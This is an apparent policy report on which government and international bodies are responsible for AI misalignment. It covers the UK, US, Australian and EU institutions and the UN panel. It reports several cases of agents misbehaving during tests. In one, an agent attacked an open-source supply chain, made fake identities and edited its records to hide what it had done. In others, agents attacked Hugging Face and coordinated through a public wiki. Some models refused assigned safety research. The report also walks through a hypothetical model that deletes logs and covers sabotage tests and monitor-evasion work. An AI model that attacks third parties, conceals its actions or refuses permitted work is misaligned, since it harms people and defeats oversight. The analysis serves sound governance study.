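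The British institute, AISI, is the best funded of the three. It has £66 million a year and more than 100 technical staff, according to its *Equipping governments with a scientific understanding of the risks*. In the institute's 2023 founding document, *Introducing the AI Safety Institute*, the UK government argued that developers' own safety research had no common standard, and that only a government could test for some dangers because the tests require secret knowledge. Some of AISI's leaders come from the companies it tests, including its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, who previously led OpenAI's governance team.

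### What their missions cover

The mission of the AI Security Institute (AISI), according to its government page, is to help governments gain a scientific understanding of the dangers of advanced AI. The mission doesn't single out any risk, but misalignment is covered in the institute's list of research areas, which includes alignment (how reliably AI systems behave as intended), control (how people can oversee systems that may be somewhat misaligned) and autonomy (whether models can copy themselves or evade control). Studying misalignment therefore fits within the mission, but AISI could stop doing so and still fulfil it.

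Ministers could tell the UK's AI Security Institute to stop working on misalignment, because the institute has no founding statute. They have already changed its subject matter once, without needing a vote in Parliament. In February 2025 they replaced "Safety" in its name with "Security", added a team on criminal misuse to work with the Home Office, and said the institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech.

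The change did not hurt the work on misalignment. A minister said in a statement recorded by the UK Parliament that risks might come "from the models themselves" as well as from people misusing them, and the institute's spending on alignment research grew afterwards. But the same minister dropped bias from the institute's work, and a later minister could drop alignment just as easily.

When Andy Burnham broke up the department responsible for AI in July 2026, the institute moved to the Cabinet Office, which also houses the officials who decide who leads when responsibility for an emergency is unclear. Responsibility for AI strategy and for getting the civil service to use AI moved there too, according to the UK government's *Machinery of Government changes*. The FAA once had a similar conflict, with a legal duty both to promote civil aviation and to keep it safe. Congress removed the duty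 to promote aviation in 1996, after critics argued that the two duties were incompatible.

The American institute also dates from November 2023, when the Commerce Department announced a US AI Safety Institute within NIST, its standards body. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed it CAISI in June 2025, according to the department's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick*. By October 2026 it had been renamed again, to CAISSI, and NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* describes its current mission.

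That mission makes the centre the government's "primary point of contact" for industry on testing. The centre is supposed to focus its evaluations on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons". Misalignment is not among the examples, and its worst forms are hard to demonstrate because nobody can responsibly run a fully realistic test of them. The centre does look for "covert, malicious behavior", but the mission mentions this only for the AI systems of America's adversaries. Misalignment was also not among the five focus areas that NIST (2026) listed in March, which mostly concerned adoption, security and competition with China.

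CAISI's staff study misalignment anyway. They have written about agents that cheat in tests, and they helped write the October practices that define a control incident. If an attacker hides instructions in a web page and an agent follows them, NIST, NSA and CISA treat the agent as having been instructed, so its actions do not count as a control incident. This keeps misuse out of the definition, which would be useful to anyone drafting a remit. The definition also has a category for near misses, but the agencies have left a common way of scoring severity for later. Without one, officials cannot say which incidents are serious enough to be their responsibility.

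NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) reports on a meeting in May where more than 400 people discussed harms from "unintended actions" alongside attacks and misuse. NIST's planned work includes clarifying the responsibilities of developers, businesses that deploy models, and users, a list that does not include government agencies.

The Australian government announced its institute in November 2025, placed it in the industry department and set aside A$29.9 million for it. The institute monitors and tests new AI systems and advises ministers and regulators. This work would cover misalignment but gives it no special priority. In May 2026 the institute agreed with its British counterpart to share research findings and collaborate on evaluation methods. It still heard about the Medicare access nine days after OpenAI's email, so partnerships with other institutes don't replace a duty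 on developers to inform it.

### Testing whether a model would sabotage safety research

If a model quietly corrupts its developer's safety research, the police have no offence to investigate, and it may not count as a cyber incident. AISI's alignment researchers test models for this behaviour. In November 2025 they published *Investigating models for misalignment*, which describes tests of three Anthropic models, one of which was not yet public.

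The researchers built a simulation in which the model works as a coding assistant inside an AI company. They gave it safety research to do, such as work on limiting the autonomy of future models, and watched for sabotage. The main difficulty is that a model may behave well because it has noticed the test. To check for this, they ran the simulation on summaries of real tasks that AISI staff had given to Anthropic's coding agent. The models could not reliably tell these runs from real use. But when asked, they could still identify the sabotage tests, apparently because the tasks themselves were recognizable as tests.

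None of the models sabotaged anything, although two of them often refused to do the work, citing concerns about the direction of the research or their involvement in their own training. The result is encouraging but fairly weak evidence of safety, because a sophisticated model might attempt sabotage only when it was confident it would succeed. AISI's researchers accept that their method might miss this.

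In *Evaluating whether AI models would sabotage AI safety research*, Kirk, Souly and colleagues tried to make the test harder to pass by luck. They started models partway through a task in which sabotage had already begun, to see whether the models would continue it. One of the four models tested was Mythos Preview, which was not open to the public, so the institute clearly has access to models that most researchers don't.

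AISI also funds outside work on the problem through its Alignment Project, which had raised £27 million by February 2026, some of it from AI companies, and chose 60 projects for its first round of grants. AISI has published work on monitoring agents and on detecting models that hide their abilities. No other body considered so far has a comparable programme.

### The institute's own rogue agents

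In July 2026, agents that AISI was testing took 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations, according to the institute's *Incident Report*. The actions occurred in 10 of 122 runs of a hacking exercise that AISI had given seven models in a simulated network. AISI had left the internet connection open so that the models could download tools, and had switched off the filters that developers use to prevent misuse. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the actions and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) confirms that the Mythos 5 actions came from nine of that model's 43 runs.

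In the most serious run, Mythos 5 attempted a supply-chain attack, planting malicious code in software that other people rely on. It submitted the code to a real open-source project and created several fake identities to press for the code's approval. When someone publicly challenged the code, the model edited its earlier activity to look harmless. A human maintainer rejected the code. Another agent left public messages offering to cooperate with agents on the same exercise, and later agents found and used the accounts it had left behind.

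AISI's security staff noticed the behaviour on July 28, when data began leaving through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. They stopped every run within an hour, and the institute published its account a week later. But the behaviour had started on July 25, and the alert came from general network monitoring because nobody had built a monitor for the test.

AISI had some warning. On July 21 it had reported that models cheated in all its tests of hacking ability, and on the same day OpenAI admitted that its models had attacked Hugging Face. AISI now says it was too slow to reconsider whether open internet access was still safe. A badly written prompt had also led agents in some runs to believe that they could not solve the exercise as intended, but agents misbehaved in other runs where they had what they needed.

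AISI's researchers then rebuilt the exercise as a simulation and studied why the model behaved as it did, which neither the police nor a cybersecurity agency could have done. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, found that the model often decided that its targets were part of the simulation and gave bad reasons for this. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that an attack would harm real people. Other companies' models behaved similarly, though to a lesser extent.

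This makes it harder to excuse a model on the grounds that it thought nobody was real. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend that testers treat such behaviour as important evidence of misalignment even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation. A remit also should not depend on what a model "knew", because they found that the model's stated beliefs changed with how the question came up.

AISI was investigating itself, as Australian officials did in the Rapid Review. It said it intended to have METR carry out an independent review, and Anthropic published a separate analysis of its own model. Those are good safeguards, but AISI chose them, and no outside body was responsible for examining the institute's tests.

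### Access by agreement

AISI gets access to advanced models through voluntary agreements with the developers, as Country News notes in *OpenAI, Anthropic AI agents implicated in new breaches*. Part of CAISI's mission is likewise to "establish voluntary agreements". A developer that dislikes the terms can refuse, offer a model too late for proper testing, or withhold details of how it trained the model. Politico reported in April 2024 that OpenAI and Meta had still not let the British institute test models before release, five months after leading companies had agreed to such tests at a summit at Bletchley Park. Access has improved a great deal since then but could get worse again.

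The institutes also cannot make anyone act on what they find. On September 28, 2026, AISI reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra carried out unauthorised supply-chain attacks in simulations more often than the company's earlier models. The finding did not oblige OpenAI to fix the model, delay it or reply. CAISI, the Commerce Department's AI centre, has no power over releases either, so the department had to use export controls when it wanted Mythos 5 withdrawn in June.

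| Element | UK AISI | US CAISI | Australian institute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mission | Partial: all serious risks of advanced AI, with misalignment as a research area | No: cyberattacks, weapons and foreign AI, though staff study control incidents | Partial: emerging AI risks in general |
| Powers | No | No | No |
| Information | Partial: sees unreleased models, but only by agreement | Partial: also by agreement | No: depends on companies and partners |
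| Capacity | Yes: large expert staff and steady funding | Partial: expert staff, small budget | Partial: new and small |
| Accountability | Partial: answers for its own tests and advice | No | No |

AISI is the only candidate so far that clearly has the necessary capacity, which the FAA lacked when it had to judge the 737 MAX. But AISI is no closer than the others to owning misalignment, because it has never had the job of preventing a disaster caused by a misaligned model.

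### Advisers or regulators

Some people would close that gap by giving the institutes legal powers. In November 2024 Peter Kyle, then Britain's technology secretary, said that he planned to make the developers' testing agreements legally binding and turn the institute into an independent body. The government has not published a bill to do this. ControlAI, a British campaign group concerned with the risk of human extinction, wants binding rules on the most powerful AI systems, and by December 2025 more than 100 British parliamentarians had backed its campaign. Its 2024 plan, *A Narrow Path*, goes further than Kyle's and would require developers to get a licence before training such systems. In the United States, Brad Carson, who leads the advocacy group ARI, has asked lawmakers in a statement to make sure that CAISI has "sufficient resources and authority".

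Their main argument is that voluntary access is least reliable when it matters most. A company with a safe model has good reason to show it to the government, but a company that suspects its new model is deceiving it has reasons to delay giving access if a rival is about to launch.

The first argument for leaving the institutes as advisers is that developers trust them. AISI explains that it can switch off a developer's filters because it is a "trusted testing partner". In July 2026 it also described attacking the monitors that leading AI companies use on their own systems, to see whether a misbehaving model could get past them. No regulator has that view of internal deployment. If the same researchers could block a release, the companies' lawyers would want to approve every conversation. Similarly, NASA collects pilots' confidential reports largely because pilots are more candid with an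 agency that can't take away their licences.

An institute with enforcement powers could still have access to companies' private information. Bank supervisors can fine a bank or remove its managers, and they see its private records because the law requires banks to provide them. AI companies may volunteer less to an institute with such powers, but it would also depend less on what they volunteer.

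I find the argument from scientific independence stronger.

 

The sabotage tests of 2025 found no sabotage, but the models could tell they were being tested. A scientist can publish that result with its uncertainties, whereas a regulator has to turn it into a yes-or-no decision and defend it in court against a company with a great deal of money at stake. Researchers who expect this may start to choose tests that are easy to defend over tests that are likely to reveal something. After the July incident, a regulator that had left the internet open during its own tests would also struggle to penalise OpenAI for an insecure sandbox.

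Legal powers would also achieve less in Britain than in the United States. Britain could make testing a condition of selling a model there, but it could not easily inspect a model that a Californian company was using only in its own offices. The United States could inspect such a model, but CAISI has far less money than AISI. CAISI's budget was $11 million when NIST asked Congress to raise it to $28 million for 2027, while the British institute's is roughly $90 million a year. Jay Obernolte, a Republican congressman and sponsor of a bill to write CAISI into law, thinks it needs close to $100 million a year, according to FedScoop's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation*. Writing the centre into law would make it harder to abolish, but would not by itself let it demand anything from a developer.

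As a compromise, a legislature could give an institute the right to test any advanced model, including one in internal use, and to publish its findings, while another body decides whether to stop a release. The National Transportation Safety Board and the FAA divide air safety in the same way. For now, an institute that caught a model sabotaging safety research could only warn the developer and its own government's ministers, and in Britain the ministers might also lack the power to act.

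## The EU AI Office and its mandate over systemic risk

The EU's AI Office is part of the European Commission, the EU's executive. It enforces a law that requires developers of the most capable models to assess and reduce large-scale risks, and the Commission counts loss of control among them. If a model sabotaged safety research, the Office could demand the developer's records, test the model and have it taken off the European market. This makes the Office the strongest counterexample to the claim that no government agency has misalignment in its mission.

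### What the AI Act covers

The EU's AI Act became law in August 2024. Most of it concerns particular uses of AI, such as sorting job applications, but Chapter V covers general-purpose models, the kind behind ChatGPT and Claude. The chapter's strictest rules apply to models with systemic risk. Article 3(65), reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, defines this as a risk "specific to the high-impact capabilities of general-purpose AI models". The risk must also have a significant impact on the EU market, because the models are widely used or because they could harm public health, safety, fundamental rights or society as a whole.

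The definition does not mention misalignment, but Recital 110, one of the explanatory paragraphs that precede the articles, lists dangers identified in international discussions, including "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent" and models that copy themselves. Courts use recitals to interpret a law, but a recital alone cannot impose a duty. The Commission, at least, reads systemic risk as including problems of control. A press release quoted by ASIS International, an association of security professionals, gives "loss of control over the model" as an example of a systemic risk.

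The Office's mandate over systemic risk covers only the more dangerous cases of misalignment. The agent that deleted PocketOS's database did not threaten the EU market or society as a whole, so the Office would have had little reason to take an interest unless the same model was deleting databases at many companies.

The European Commission's *Article 51* sets out which models the strictest rules apply to. Officials presume that a model is capable enough to qualify if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, roughly the scale of the largest models of 2023. The Commission can also apply these rules to a model below the threshold, and it can change the threshold as training becomes more efficient. Under Article 52, a developer whose model crosses the threshold must notify the Commission within two weeks.

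Article 55 then requires the developer to test the model, including by attacking it; to assess and reduce systemic risks; to report serious incidents "without undue delay"; and to protect the model from theft. The duty to reduce risks covers those that arise during development as well as after release.

Under Article 90, a scientific panel of independent experts can also send the Office a "qualified alert" if it suspects that a model poses a concrete risk at EU level. The alert gives the Office grounds to investigate but does not force it to act.

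The Office's main powers are in four articles:

| Article | Power |
|---|---|
| 91 | Demand documents and information from a developer |
| 92 | Evaluate a model, with access to its source code if necessary, and appoint outside experts to help |
| 93 | Require a developer to obey the rules or reduce a risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall a model |
| 101 | Fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

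A company can also be fined for giving misleading answers or refusing access to a model (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). For Alphabet, Google's parent company, 3% of turnover would be more than €9 billion, according to *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026). Before ordering a company to do anything, officials can negotiate with it and make its promises legally binding, as they do in competition cases.

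The AI Office is not independent of the Commission. Under Article 3(47), any reference to the Office in the Act means the Commission. The Commission also negotiates trade with the United States, where most of the developers are based.

### What the Code of Practice asks of developers

Article 55 gives little detail on how a company should assess a systemic risk. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), which independent experts drafted, provides the details. Signing is voluntary, and a company that signs can use the Code to show that it complies with the Act.

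According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, signatories must always assess four risks: weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and loss of control. An appendix to the Code names misalignment with human intent as one possible source of loss of control. A signatory therefore cannot leave misalignment out of its assessment just because nobody has been hurt yet.

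The company first writes a framework that describes how it will manage these risks and what level of risk it will accept. For each risk it sets measurable tiers, at least one of which the model has not yet reached. It then works out how the model could cause harm, tests the model, and estimates how likely and severe the harm would be. It may continue to develop, sell or use the model only if it judges the risks acceptable, with a margin for error.

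The Code also requires companies to assign responsibility for these risks internally. A company can do this by putting a senior executive, such as the head of research, in charge of managing the risks and having another executive who does not run research or products monitor that work. A developer that follows the Code therefore has a named person responsible for loss-of-control risk, which most governments lack.

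### A model that hides its actions

Suppose a company that has signed the Code is testing a new coding model that it plans to sell in Europe. Against its instructions, the model turns off a slow security check, then deletes the log entries that would have shown this. An engineer finds out by comparing the logs with a backup. Nobody outside the company has been affected.

The Office would probably know that the model existed, because the company must notify the Commission when a model crosses the computing threshold. It should also have the company's framework, but it would not yet know about the deleted log entries.

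The Code's definition of deception includes evading oversight, for example by noticing a test and deliberately doing badly on it. The company would have to consider how a model that hides its actions might escape control, and test for related behaviour. If it judged the risk unacceptable, it would have to stop and reduce the risk before continuing.

A company might retrain a model to stop tampering with logs, but the model could learn to hide its actions in a way the tests miss. The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice requires companies to describe the limits of their safety measures. Its example of such a limit is that training on bad behaviour can make later instances harder to identify.

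If the company decides to go ahead, it must give the Office a Model Report by the time it releases the model. The report must explain why the company considers the risks acceptable and under what conditions that judgement would no longer hold. It must also include the results of all relevant tests and at least five randomly chosen samples from each, so that officials can look at some of the model's behaviour themselves.

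The company does not need the Office's permission to release the model. An official unconvinced by the report could ask for more samples, demand documents under Article 91, evaluate the model under Article 92, and require changes or a recall under Article 93. This could take months, and customers would already be using the model.

The system works less well if the company abandons the release. The duty to report serious incidents would not help, because the Act defines them by the harm they cause. The definition, quoted by the law firm DLA Piper (2025), covers death or serious injury to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, violations of fundamental rights, and serious harm to property or the environment. A deleted log entry does not meet this definition, so the Office might never learn what the model had done unless an employee used the Office's whistleblower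 channel.

Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, criticise American state laws for a similar gap. They argue that companies should have to report loss of control even when it harms nobody, and that reports are most useful when governments learn something unexpected from them. A report of a model hiding evidence of its actions would be a good example, since other developers may be training models in the same way.

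The Code sets short deadlines for reporting damage caused by a model. Signatories have two days to report a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure and five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach, including one in which a model copies its own weights out of the company. California allows 15 days for most incidents.

### Enforcement since August 2026

The duties on developers began to apply in August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until August 2, 2026, 12 days after OpenAI admitted that its models had attacked Hugging Face. WSGR Data Advisor (2026), a law firm's newsletter, notes that models released before August 2025 have a transitional period, so some of them do not yet have to comply.

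The July 2026 amendments known as the Digital Omnibus delayed parts of the Act, but not the rules on general-purpose models. The rules on high-risk uses now take effect in December 2027 and August 2028, according to the Chinese news report *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026). Christoph, writing while the amendments were still being negotiated, said they would also put the Office in charge of AI systems built by the developer of the underlying model. That would help the Office supervise agents as well as the models they run on, but it would also give a small staff more work.

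The Office sent its first formal requests for information on August 24. Mätzler writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that developers of models with systemic risk had to answer extra questions about Article 55. According to Cornelißen, more than 30 companies received requests, and most of them were not already talking to the Office informally.

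The Office was slower to use its powers on the Hugging Face attack. Brando Benifei, who helped steer the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the attack from a company's blog post. Herbosch and Hannes Bastians (2026) report in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that OpenAI disclosed the attack to the Office. Both accounts can be true if the disclosure reached the Office after the blog post appeared.

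In mid-October Henna Virkkunen, the technology commissioner, said that the Office had sent requests about security, outside evaluation and the monitoring of models. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) relays a report that the requests went to both companies and concerned the Hugging Face attack and the three organisations that Anthropic's models had got into. The Office had decided that the documents the companies volunteered were not enough. It therefore acted on the Hugging Face attack, but the public learned this only 12 weeks after OpenAI's admission.

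Two other incidents show how much still depends on the developer. In September OpenAI confirmed that its agents had used a wiki in the Austrian city of Graz as a message board, and the Commission said that the company had filed an incident report. A few days later, researchers revealed that in May OpenAI's agents had attacked RubyGems, which distributes software components. Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* reported that the company had filed no formal report on the attack, although the Office knew about it and was in contact with OpenAI. The law does not make clear how serious an incident must be before a developer has to report it, but it is odd that OpenAI reported the use of the wiki and not the attack.

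The Commission's public language became tougher. On September 11, its spokesman Thomas Regnier told developers to "get their house in order" and said the Commission could recall models in extreme cases. It does not appear to have recalled a model or fined a developer.

The Office has few staff for this work. A Commission official said in July that it had 145 staff, including 38 on AI safety and 34 on regulation and compliance (Soares, 2026, *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*). Stan (2026) reports in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* that the evaluation unit has 36. Britain's AI Security Institute, which has no enforcement powers, employs more than 100 technical staff. The Commission has asked for 38 more people in the 2027 budget. Christoph reports that Pour Demain, a think tank, recommended at least 160 staff for supervising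 general-purpose models by 2030.

Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*, describes criticism in Brussels of the pace of enforcement and the resources behind it. The Commission's defenders can point to its record with the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. Christoph notes that the Commission opened a case against X within months of gaining powers under that law. None of its early cases led to a fine in the first year, but companies began to take the rules more seriously. He adds that the team behind those cases was larger and had years of experience enforcing competition law.

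Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, one of the groups that urged the Commission to act early, told Soares that the Office should concentrate on the few companies with the most capable models. She also warned against ignoring loss of control just because there had been no visible "warning shot". That seems the best use of 38 people, especially since they would otherwise tend to work on whichever incident was in the news.

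### Models that stay inside the company

The hardest question for the Office is whether its powers cover internal deployment. IAPP's *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act* explains that Article 2(8) excludes research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, and that the definition of a general-purpose model has a similar exception. OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face during a test, so Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raises the question of whether the Act covers models that escape from a test. Constantin (2026) reports in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that lawyers disagree about this.

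The Office could reasonably argue that the rules cover a company's conduct before release if the company intends to sell the model in Europe. Article 55 covers risks from development, and the Commission's guidelines date the start of a model's life from its main training run. Recital 97 also suggests that purely internal use is exempt only if it is not essential to a product or service for others and does not affect people's rights. A model that writes most of a company's code, or checks the safety of the models the company sells, might well be essential.

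One of the two models in the Hugging Face attack was a commercial product, which made it easier to connect the incident to the Act. If both had been experimental, OpenAI would have had a stronger argument that the Office had no authority over the test. Herbosch and Bastians conclude that this incident was reportable but that future ones may not be.

The Code covers activity inside the company that the Act does not clearly cover. Signatories agree to assess risks throughout development, and a Model Report must describe how the company uses the model to build, oversee or evaluate other models. If a company used a model to run safety tests and the model faked them, the company would have to tell the Office about that use in order to sell the model. But the report is due only at release, and a company that never sells the model in Europe does not have to write one.

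### Military uses and companies that do not sign

Article 2(3) of the AI Act excludes AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. National governments want to keep control of these matters, so the EU would have struggled to include them. If a company sells the same model to an army and to the public, the public version remains covered, and the Office might learn about a dangerous tendency that both versions share. A model built only for an army would be outside the Office's authority, even if it behaved dangerously.

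National security laws can also limit what the Office learns about civilian models. Signatories may redact parts of a Model Report if their country's security laws require it. The US government could therefore prevent the Office from reading about a dangerous capability in a model that Europeans use every day.

Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI have signed the Code. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, the relevant chapter here. Meta has refused to sign but must still meet the duties in Article 55, and Christoph notes that under the Commission's guidelines, companies outside the Code should expect more requests for information. But only the Code explicitly requires companies to assess loss of control. If Meta left it out of its assessment, the Commission would have to argue from the Act's broad definition of systemic risk and from Recital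 110. The Commission would have a good case, but no court has yet decided a similar one.

### Companies that mark their own work

Developers choose their own risk tiers, run most of the tests and decide whether the results are acceptable. The FAA relied on Boeing in a similar way with the 737 MAX, and the Office has even fewer people to check each company's work.

The Code's tiers also suit some risks better than others. Companies must base them on a model's capabilities, but can choose whether to include its propensities, meaning how it tends to behave. This works quite well for biological weapons, where the main question is how much a model could help someone, but less well for misalignment, where the main question is what the model does when nobody has asked it to cause harm. The coding model that deleted its log entries might be no more capable than the company's previous model, so discovering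 the deletions might not move it into a higher tier. The company would still have to consider the behaviour in its overall judgement, but would have more room to explain it away.

The argument for letting companies evaluate their own models is that no regulator could test every model from scratch, and companies know their own models best. Several rules make it harder for companies to mislead officials. Their evaluation methods must match the state of the art, they must normally involve outside evaluators, and they can be fined for giving false information. After release, they must also give independent researchers free access to the model, including a version with as few safeguards as possible. If the Office used its evaluation powers on even a few models a year, companies would have to assume that it might evaluate theirs too. But such checks would need more people who can design tests that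 a deceptive model would not recognise as tests.

### Reach outside Europe

The Act applies to any company that sells a model in the EU, wherever it is based. This gives the Office a good deal of influence over developers in California, because few want to lose the European market and fines depend on worldwide turnover. A safety measure introduced for Europe might also protect people elsewhere, since maintaining a separate European version of a model can be more trouble than applying the measure everywhere.

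The strongest power in Article 93 is to take a model off the European market. If its developer kept using the model in its San Francisco offices, Europeans would lose access to it but would not be much safer from anything it did online.

Political pressure may also weaken the Office's influence. Soares reports that after the Commission announced an €890 million fine on Google under a different law, President Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies and said it would pay "a very big price". Officials considering a recall of an American model would have to expect a similar reaction.

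Cooperation could partly make up for this. Arnold and Llerena point out that Article 78(5) lets the Commission share confidential information with foreign regulators under an agreement. The Office could tell an American agency what it found in a Model Report, and that agency could then inspect the company. The United States would need an agency with the authority to carry out such inspections.

### How the AI Office scores as an owner

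| Element | Score |
|---|---|
| Mission | Yes: large-scale risks from the most capable models on the EU market, including loss of control |
| Powers | Partial: can demand changes, recall models and impose large fines, but its authority over internal use is disputed |
| Information | Partial: receives Model Reports and can demand documents, but companies need not report a near miss that harms nobody |
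| Capacity | Partial: 38 people on AI safety in July 2026 |
| Accountability | Yes: the Commission answers to the European Parliament and the EU's courts for how it enforces the Act |

The AI Office's mandate covers misalignment, at least for the worst risks from models that companies sell in Europe. But misalignment could still begin where no agency is looking. A developer could use its best model only internally for a year, including to train the next one, and then discover that the model had been hiding its actions the whole time. If the developer had never sold the model in Europe, it could plausibly argue that it didn't have to report this to the AI Office.

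## International scientific bodies as assessors of loss of control

Several international bodies now assess the risk that people will lose control of AI systems, which means working out how likely and how serious it is. Managing the risk means deciding what to do about it and making sure that people do it, but no international body can order an AI developer to do anything.

Governments sometimes deliberately separate assessing a risk from deciding what to do about it. In the early 1990s, Britain's agriculture ministry was responsible for both the beef industry and the safety of beef. Ministers reassured the public about mad cow disease until 1996, when the government announced that it had probably infected people. The EU later set up the European Food Safety Authority, whose scientists assess dangers in food but cannot ban anything. In 2013 they found that three common insecticides posed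 risks to bees, and the European Commission restricted all three that year.

The Commission could act quickly because it already had power over pesticides. When no agency owns a risk, nobody has the job of acting on the scientists' findings. An assessor can still describe the danger, point out which evidence is missing and give worried officials something to cite.

### The International AI Safety Report

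The *International AI Safety Report 2026* is the second edition of an assessment that governments requested at the 2023 Bletchley Park summit. The British government chose its chair, Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist who helped pioneer modern AI. More than 30 countries and international organisations nominate advisers, who comment on drafts, but Bengio and his writers decide what goes in. The listed nominators include China but not the United States. Britain's AI Security Institute supplies much of the secretariat, so the report depends partly on an institute that British ministers can redirect.

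The International AI Safety Report can cover any general-purpose AI, but the 2026 edition is limited to risks that arise from the most capable systems and drops topics such as copyright. The report does not recommend policies, although it comes close when it advises that managing loss of control "could require substantial advance preparation".

The International AI Safety Report of February 2026 lists three conditions for a loss of control. An AI system would need the ability to undermine human control, a tendency to use that ability harmfully, and a setting that gave it the opportunity. According to the report, existing systems showed early signs of the necessary abilities but could not yet work independently for long enough to cause a loss of control.

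The International AI Safety Report says that expert opinion on the likelihood of loss of control "varies greatly". Some experts consider it implausible, while others think it likely enough to deserve attention because the consequences could be so severe. The report attributes the disagreement to different expectations about what AI will be able to do, how it will tend to behave and where people will use it, which helps officials see what new evidence should change their minds. But it does not estimate how many experts hold each view, so ministers can cite it to support either acting or waiting.

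### The UN's scientific panel

The UN General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) in August 2025. The following February, it appointed the panel's 40 members to three-year terms by a vote of 117 to 2. The United States voted against, though two of the members are American. Members serve as individuals and promise not to take instructions from any government.

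The panel's mandate covers the opportunities, risks and effects of AI, a much broader scope than that of Bengio's other report. Its annual reports must be relevant to policy without prescribing any, and it can publish shorter briefs on urgent issues. The General Assembly excluded military uses, so the panel could not assess a case in which an army's AI system stopped obeying its commanders, even if a civilian version of the same model had the same fault.

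The panel published a preliminary report in July 2026, about three months after its first meeting. Its section on AI agents warns that the risk of losing control "grows significantly" as people give agents more independence, and that current oversight cannot adequately handle models that hide their intentions or recognise tests. The section does not mention the experts who find such scenarios implausible, although documenting disagreement is part of the panel's job. A disclaimer says the members broadly agree with the report but need not endorse every point, so readers cannot tell whether any member disagreed with this warning.

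Bengio is also one of the panel's two chairs. In a statement published by the United Nations, he went further and warned, on his own behalf rather than the panel's, that science cannot guarantee that increasingly capable AI will not cause "catastrophic harm".

In September the panel published a brief on July's attack on Hugging Face. The panel's press release, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), identifies the obvious lesson that people neglected basic cybersecurity. It also raises the graver concern that current training methods can lead agents to adopt their own goals, knowingly break safety instructions and conceal what they do. The panel does not predict a severe loss of control, but it does not treat its uncertainty as evidence that AI will stay controllable. This is more useful to an official than a statement that experts disagree, because it makes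 clear that the disagreement is no reason for comfort.

The two bodies that Bengio helps lead define loss of control differently. The panel's brief defines it as people being unable to reliably "direct, constrain or stop" an autonomous system. The Safety Report also requires that regaining control be extremely costly or impossible. OpenAI's failure to keep its models in their sandbox is much closer to the first definition than the second. A government that wanted to write a scientific definition into law would have to choose between the two, because the bodies have not agreed on one.

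### The network of AI institutes

The international network of government AI institutes first met in San Francisco in November 2024. Its ten members included Britain, the United States, Japan, Kenya and the EU, but not China. In December 2025 the members renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, dropping the word "safety". Each government sends staff from its own institute or an equivalent office, and no outside body appoints experts to the network.

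The network mainly works on how to test AI. Its members can agree on good testing practice, but no government has to adopt it. In an early trial on a Meta model, they found that small differences in method could affect the results. A later exercise, published in July 2025, examined whether agents would leak private data, assist with fraud or carry out cyberattacks, in order to improve the tests rather than to judge the models.

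The network does not appear to have published an assessment of loss of control or a statement of how far its members disagree about it. Its work could still help to settle such disagreements. If two institutes test the same model for sabotage and get different answers, they can compare methods to find out why, which surveys of expert opinion cannot do. But the UN panel lists the network among several forums that are each "thematic, partial and ad hoc", and wants something more sustained.

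### How climate science reached policy

People who want a global assessor for AI usually have the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) in mind. Two UN bodies founded it in 1988, and 195 governments now belong to it. It assesses published research but does none of its own. Every six or seven years, hundreds of volunteer scientists write the assessment and answer tens of thousands of comments on their drafts. Government delegates then approve the summary for policymakers line by line, while the scientists make sure the wording stays faithful to the evidence.

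The IPCC also has a fixed vocabulary for uncertainty, in which "likely" means a probability of at least 66% and "very likely" at least 90%. In 2001 it judged that greenhouse gases were "likely" to have caused most of the recent warming. It raised this to "very likely" in 2007 and called the human influence on warming "unequivocal" in 2021, so anyone could see how the scientists' view had changed. The Safety Report's phrase "varies greatly" doesn't allow this comparison between editions.

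Careful wording would not have carried these findings into policy without other help, including that governments had approved the summaries themselves, which made them awkward to disown. The members of a treaty agreed in 1992 also met every year and needed scientific advice for their negotiations. In the 2015 Paris Agreement, they set a goal of trying to limit warming to 1.5°C, and they asked the IPCC what it would take. The IPCC reported in 2018 that carbon dioxide emissions had to reach net zero around 2050.

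The British government then asked the Climate Change Committee, its official adviser on emissions targets, what the finding meant for Britain. The committee recommended a target of net zero by 2050, and Parliament made it law in June 2019, eight months after the IPCC's report. The finding reached legislators quickly because a national body already had the job of receiving it and Parliament already had a law to amend.

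### Where AI differs from the climate

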